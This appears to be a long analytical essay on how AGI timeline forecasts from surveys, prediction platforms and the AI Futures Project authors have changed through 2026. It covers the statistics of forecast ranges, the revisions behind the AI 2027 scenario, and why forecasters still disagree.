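Forecasting benchmarks accurately doesn't show that someone has the right date for AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI explains that some people expect AGI to take decades because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress toward it, not because they expect low scores. Eli Lifland and the researcher Ege Erdil, whose AGI dates are far apart, disagree about how well benchmarks measure that progress.

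Even the survey's HLMI question is hard to interpret. Epoch AI gives the usual definition, which includes physical work, but AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the question as covering only cognitive tasks.

Forecasters who misjudged benchmark progress should change their AGI date more if they thought AGI depended mainly on that progress. LEAP's median expert expected AGI in 2050, 24 years after the survey. Suppose 8 of those years were for progress that benchmarks measure and 16 were for solving other problems, such as reliability or learning on the job. If benchmark progress is twice as fast as expected, AGI comes four years sooner, in 2046. If all 24 years were for benchmark progress, the same doubling in speed brings AGI in 2038.

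The recent misses also share causes. Better reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming at the same time, and probably revenue as well. If the errors on *n* questions all have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as this many independent errors:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

If the errors on ten questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.7 (an illustrative figure), the ten provide only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent questions. A forecaster who predicted progress that was too slow on all ten may have made a single mistake, such as expecting the faster trend after 2024 to fade.

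The errors we can see also depend on the current date. Until AGI exists, an AGI forecast can be proven wrong only once its predicted year has passed, so every failure on record was too early. Before 2054, the forecast of that year for mathematics could only turn out to be too late. Mathematics was also one of dozens of tasks for which researchers forecast dates, and picking out the most surprising one exaggerates their general error.

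Questions with a fixed date avoid this because the forecasts can turn out either too high or too low. The AI Digest forecasts for the end of 2025 had mixed results, while the LEAP forecasts that Todd compared were mostly too low. The LEAP results are better evidence than the mathematics miss alone that the panel underestimates how fast AI will improve, but they cover less than two years of a 24-year forecast.

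## How the range of forecasts has changed

As AI has improved faster than forecasters expected, most of them have moved their dates for superhuman AI earlier. Their ranges also span fewer years, but a range narrows automatically as its median gets closer. Relative to the time remaining, most forecasts are about as uncertain as before. Some groups that used to disagree now nearly agree, but the gap between the earliest and latest forecasters is as large as ever relative to the time remaining.

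### Measuring a range

The simplest measure is the width of a forecast's range in years. A second measure, relative width, divides this by the number of years from the forecast's date to its median. A third is how much forecasters disagree with each other.

A lognormal distribution shows why width alone is misleading. It is a common model for waiting times, with a long tail on the late side, and the logarithm of the wait follows an ordinary bell curve with a spread of σ. If the median wait is *m* years:

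25% point = *m* × e^(−0.674σ)

75% point = *m* × e^(0.674σ)

With σ = 1, these points are at 0.51*m* and 1.96*m*, so the width of the range is always 1.45 times the median wait. A forecaster whose median is 45 years away has a range of about 65 years, and one whose median is 18 years away has a range of about 26. The second range is narrower only because its median is closer, and both forecasters give a 50% chance that the true wait is within about a factor of two of their median.

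Most of the figures below come from the surveys, panels and platforms in earlier sections. The last row is Scott Alexander's personal forecast from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, which defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Forecast | Made | Milestone | 25% | 50% | 75% | Width (years) | Width ÷ wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | HLMI | – | 2061 | – | – | – |
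| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AGI, judged by Bostrom | about 2054 | about 2077 | 2100 | 46 | 0.8 |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | AGI, judged by Bostrom | about 2040 | about 2056 | about 2087 | 47 | 1.4 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AGI | about 2029 | 2041 | about 2083 | 54 | 3.0 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | HLMI | about 2033 | 2047 | 2090s | about 60 | 2.5 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | – | 2042 | – | – | – |
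| Metaculus | December 2024 | General AI | 2027 | 2032 | 2043 | 16 | 2.2 |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | General AI | 2028 | 2033 | 2045 | 17 | 2.2 |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | General AI | 2028 | 2030 | 2036 | 9 | about 2 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, agreed by the panel | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 26 | 1.1 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2026 | AGI | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 | 18 | about 2.3 |

(Dates with "about" are interpolations between published points.)

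Over about a year, the range of Metaculus forecasts for when general AI will arrive narrowed from 17 years to 9. The expected wait shrank by almost the same proportion, so the width of the range relative to the wait barely changed.

The relative width of the experts' range is slightly greater on LEAP (about 1.5) than in the 2022 tournament (1.4) when LEAP's range includes the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Including that chance puts the 25% point at about 2042, the median at about 2057 and the 75% point somewhere in the late 2080s. LEAP's own dates leave it out, which reduces the relative width to 1.1 and makes the experts seem more certain than in 2022.

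Comparisons between series are less reliable. Unlike LEAP's ranges, AI Impacts' ranges include disagreement among researchers, which alone could explain much of the difference between 2.5 and 1.1.

A forecaster's uncertainty can grow relative to the expected wait as the predicted date moves closer. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's 10% and 90% points for an Automated Coder (AC) were 57 years apart, about nine times the wait until his median date. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put his points at June 2027 and October 2070. The gap had narrowed to 43 years, but it was now 13 times the wait, because his median had moved to less than three and a half years away. He still gave a 10% chance that automated coding would take more than four decades.

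### Which groups have converged

Gaps between medians also shrink automatically as the dates get closer. If one forecaster expects to wait 40 years and another 20, they are 20 years apart. If both halve their estimates, they are only ten years apart, but one still expects to wait twice as long as the other. The ratio of the two waits therefore gives a fairer comparison:

| Forecasters | Gap between medians | Longer wait ÷ shorter wait |
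|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and experts on AGI, 2022 → 2026 | 21 → 3 years | 1.7 → 1.1 |
| AI researchers (HLMI) and Metaculus (general AI), 2022 → 2024 | 20 → 10 years | 2.2 → 2.5 |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo on AGI, 2021 → January 2026 | 31 → 4 years | 5 → 1.8 |
| Experts and Kokotajlo on AGI, 2022 → spring 2026 | 29 → 21 years | 7 → 7 |

Superforecasters now largely agree with experts, and Lifland largely agrees with Kokotajlo. The other two gaps shrank only because all the forecast dates moved closer to the present. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten described the dates under discussion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mostly from people who expect current methods to fail. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts much earlier since the spring, so its gap with the experts is probably wider now, although the expert panel's forecasts may have moved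 too.

### How the AI Futures authors revised their dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have published an unusually complete record of how their forecasts have changed. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, which they define roughly as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The April 2026 figures subtract a year and a half from those dates because Kokotajlo and Lifland later moved their forecasts earlier by that amount.

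| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

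**Before *AI 2027*.** In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates because he thought that people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it. He moved to 2050 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. He no longer remembers exactly why he then moved to 2038, and he attributes his move to 2035 at least partly to spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. He later moved to 2032 because of early results from his own model.

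Kokotajlo's median fell to 2027 around the time he joined OpenAI in 2022, and was still there when the team began writing the scenario in January 2024. He moved it to 2028 shortly before publication, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. He suspected he found the argument convincing because gains from the first stage of training had recently slowed.

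Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July 2025, after the team corrected errors in its model and a trial found that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In December, the project published its new AI Futures Model, which pushed the dates back further. With Lifland's median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the AC, moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one.

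The project's December post attributed about two years of this five-year difference to a smaller modeled speedup from automating AI research. The old model did not account for new ideas getting harder to find, so if AI permanently doubled research productivity, progress in the model stayed twice as fast forever. A bug also made the benefits of partial automation too large. Slower projected growth in chips and staff added a year, counting the chips needed for experiments added another, and revised estimates of other inputs added the last. Most of the delay therefore came from correcting the model, not from new evidence about AI.

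Earlier in April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Kokotajlo's median for the AC had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Because of METR's revised time horizons and newer models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC would need, from three working years to one.

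The shorter doubling time mattered more than the lower requirement. In a plain extrapolation from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of one hour, the shorter doubling time brings Kokotajlo's date forward by about 19 months, and the lower requirement by another six. The model's forecast moved less because its trend already curved upward.

**Forecasts moved earlier again in August.** The medians for the AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The team had added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo also considered how closely events had followed *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the AC would arrive in mid-2027, so he set his date one month earlier than the model's. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its chance of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

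From August, Lifland and colleagues also based all their forecasts on the assumption that AI development would go as fast as technically possible. Until then, some of them had assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, while their published notes implied that they had allowed for a slowdown. Small differences between the August dates and earlier ones may come partly from this change.

The November update was much larger. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) moved from about 2030 to 2027, and Kokotajlo, who had given a 50% chance of one before 2029, now also expected it in 2027. They and their co-authors gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's investigation of Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's forecast from three months earlier, the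 chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues reached the new dates in several ways. When they kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate, the median date for the SAR was February 2027. The date was later when they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the remaining simulations than in most of the fast ones. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

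Keeping only those simulations takes METR's estimate at face value, but a very surprising measurement is also more likely to be wrong. Suppose the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 was 4% beforehand, and that an investigation would report one 60% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that it is real is then:

(0.04 × 0.6) ÷ (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

The 60% and 10% are only for illustration, and someone who thinks METR's work is more reliable should end up well above 20%. The original 4% may also have been too low. Two of the simpler methods used other evidence (staff estimates of how much AI helps them and Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated) and gave mid-2028 and late 2027. These results make the update more credible, though much of the evidence still comes from one company.

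Lifland has also moved his forecast earlier. At the time of *AI 2027*, he expected the superhuman coder in 2030, later than the December 2028 his model gave, because he thought the model probably contained mistakes. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he expected the SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027.

### The year in the title

When the AI 2027 scenario came out, its authors' medians were 2028 and 2031, and 2027 was close to their *most likely* year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, compared it to an 80th-percentile fast case and said it wasn't the team's precise median. When the project published its new model in December 2025, several newspapers nonetheless reported that the authors had delayed their prediction from 2027.

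The most likely year and the median can be far apart when a forecast has a long late tail. In a lognormal distribution:

most likely wait = median wait × e^(−σ²)

With σ = 1, the most likely wait is only 37% of the median wait. If a forecaster's median in April 2025 was mid-2031, about six years away, their most likely date would be in the second half of 2027. Lifland could therefore name 2027 as the most likely year without thinking AGI would probably arrive by then.

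The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a delay of about three years, with superintelligence now due in 2034, but it compared the old most likely year with dates from the new model. It also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published its forecast. The model's website showed results from Lifland's inputs by default, and several newspapers presented these as Kokotajlo's view. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's actual AGI median moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's moved about three and a half.

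The authors concede that they hadn't displayed their medians very prominently, and a scenario called *AI 2027* was likely to cause this confusion. They wrote to each publication. According to the comments on their clarification, only one replied, and it denied making a mistake.

The AI critic Gary Marcus took the revision as proof that the scenario had never been well founded. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he wrote in late 2025 that AGI wasn't coming in 2027 and that Kokotajlo now agreed it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. Kokotajlo's median was then around 2030, so the second claim was roughly right. But a shift of about two years in a very uncertain forecast was weak evidence that AGI was far away, and Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier by more than that.

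### Other people who changed their minds

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave three lectures in November. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years and some risk within six to 12 months. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that, without a slowdown, Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano says he used to see the risk as hypothetical and in the future, and now sees it as severe and near-term. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano might have described much the same future in 2016, apart from the timing.

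Dwarkesh Patel's timelines lengthened and then shortened in under two years. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that trying to use language models for his own work had lengthened his timelines, because the models couldn't learn on the job as a person does. Early in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He changed his mind after seeing AI's progress in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, and considering what it implied for AI research.

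In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says it is naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all office work. His new forecast depends on AI automating AI research first.

Mowshowitz also moved in both directions. He modestly lengthened his timelines in 2025 after GPT-5's release, as he explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*. Without a slowdown, he would now be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028.

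Ege Erdil's forecast has changed less. In 2025 he expected full automation in the 2040s, and Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that his median is now 2040. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge, although their headline dates are more than a decade apart.

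Medians can exaggerate how much forecasters disagree. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 55% chance has a median within the next few years. For someone who gives it 45%, the median falls in the slower scenarios and could easily be in the 2030s. A ten-point difference in probability can therefore move the median by a decade.

### Why forecasters still disagree

One person's dates can vary a lot depending on the event being forecast. Alexander's median for AGI is 2034, and he gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work within ten years after that. This puts his date for the second milestone at roughly 2044.

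Different definitions can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and LEAP's. The AI Futures Project gives the much earlier date, although its milestone, TED-AI, requires more skill than LEAP's AGI. LEAP's requirements for a commercial product and agreement among the panelists could add several years, but probably not twenty.

Forecasters disagree about how strongly AI will speed up its own development, and Alexander calls this one of the biggest gaps in his thinking. This disagreement matters less for the SAR than one might expect, because one of the AI Futures Project's extrapolations gives a SAR by the end of 2027 even if the recent pace continues without further acceleration.

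The loop matters more for what comes next. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Many people who forecast later dates think that, once AI research is automated, AI will need data from other fields before it can match experts there, and that data may be slow to collect. METR's results are not evidence against that view. Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments caused some of Anthropic's acceleration, and METR's finding about *training* compute doesn't rule this out.

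This objection seems strong for TED-AI, because AI can test a new training method on a company's own chips but might have to wait months to find out whether a business plan or a medical treatment worked. However, a SAR might find ways to learn from much less data, which human researchers have not yet managed.

**Expected slowdowns.** Limits on chip production mostly affect the late tails of forecasts. A deliberate slowdown could explain some of the gap between medians, because the AI Futures dates assume there won't be one and LEAP's allow for it. LEAP's unconditional probability of an agreed AGI by 2039 is about 20% (25% × 80%). If the AI Futures Project's chance of TED-AI before 2028 is 50%, lowering it to LEAP's 20% would require a 60% chance of a slowdown lasting more than a decade. Few people seem to expect that, so the no-slowdown assumption explains only part of the gap.

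On LEAP, people chosen for their forecasting record give similar forecasts to people chosen for their expertise. That comparison doesn't test for self-selection, which probably affects Metaculus and the AI Futures Project more. Self-selection is hard to correct for. Lifland tried in 2021 and arrived at a median of 2060, which he soon decided was far too late.

In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But forecasters also disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress toward AGI, so another year of good results may not bring their timelines closer together.

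In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasters should now give more weight to records of AI agents' real work inside companies. In November, he and the AI Futures Project updated their forecasts in opposite directions after seeing new data from inside AI companies. Naam looked at how often agents finish ordinary tasks, while the AI Futures Project looked at how fast a company's models were improving.

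Forecasters agree partly because they influence each other. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a published debate, says his views depend heavily on whom he has talked to most recently. After talking to certain sceptical friends, he thinks the median wait for superintelligence is decades.

The AI Futures forecasters describe similar influences. Kokotajlo moved his date later in 2025 partly because of Lifland's argument, and gave his end-of-2029 median after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt. In August 2026 he used a longer doubling time for the coding speed-up partly because he trusted their judgment. Learning from well-informed colleagues is sensible, but it makes the agreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters, because their forecasts rest partly on the same evidence.

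Part of the remaining gap may exist because LEAP's experts gave their dates before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem or METR published its findings. If they have since moved their dates about two years earlier, as Metaculus users did, those dates are still about twenty years later than the AI Futures Project's.

### What a steady drift says about past forecasts

If a forecaster already expects to give AGI by 2045 a higher probability next year, she should raise it now. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later:

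*P*(today) = average of possible *P*(next year)

A forecaster can expect to change her mind later and still have no reason to change her forecast now. Suppose she gives AGI by 2045 a 30% chance and expects a major result next year. If the result has a 25% chance of raising her forecast to 60% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 20%, her expected forecast after the result is still 30%.

The rule applies exactly to the probability for a fixed year but only approximately to the median, which should move slightly later each year that AGI doesn't arrive. If the researchers' 2016 forecast for HLMI had been lognormal with σ = 1 and a median of 2061, eight and a half years without HLMI should have moved the median about three years later by the end of 2024. It actually moved 19 years earlier, so the evidence that arrived in between must have strongly favoured early dates.

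Even a perfect forecaster could make one large revision after a surprise. A long run of revisions in one direction is more suspicious, because after the first few the forecaster should have expected the next one. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved earlier four times by the end of 2022, then later four times up to January 2026, and his forecasts have moved earlier three times since. These 11 moves include only two changes of direction. If each move were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer changes would happen about 5% of the time. This is a rough test, because the milestones weren't always identical and he chose when to report a new date. Still, the pattern suggests that he tended to react too little to new evidence at first and then kept moving the same way as more arrived.

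Mowshowitz thinks many people who recently updated their forecasts were correcting earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting a faster pace for months before METR confirmed it. He notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, because the companies had commercial reasons to exaggerate and their past predictions were often too early. In a forum discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, a sceptic pointed out that Dario Amodei had predicted something like AGI in two to three years, then gave the same timeframe 20 months later.

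Extrapolating the drift in forecasts is also risky. At the start of 2025, five years of revisions suggested that forecast dates would keep getting earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Mowshowitz and Patel all changed to later dates that year, then to earlier ones in 2026. Tadepalli thinks people are now updating too quickly. If he is right, forecasters will, in 2027, push some of the dates they gave in November later again.
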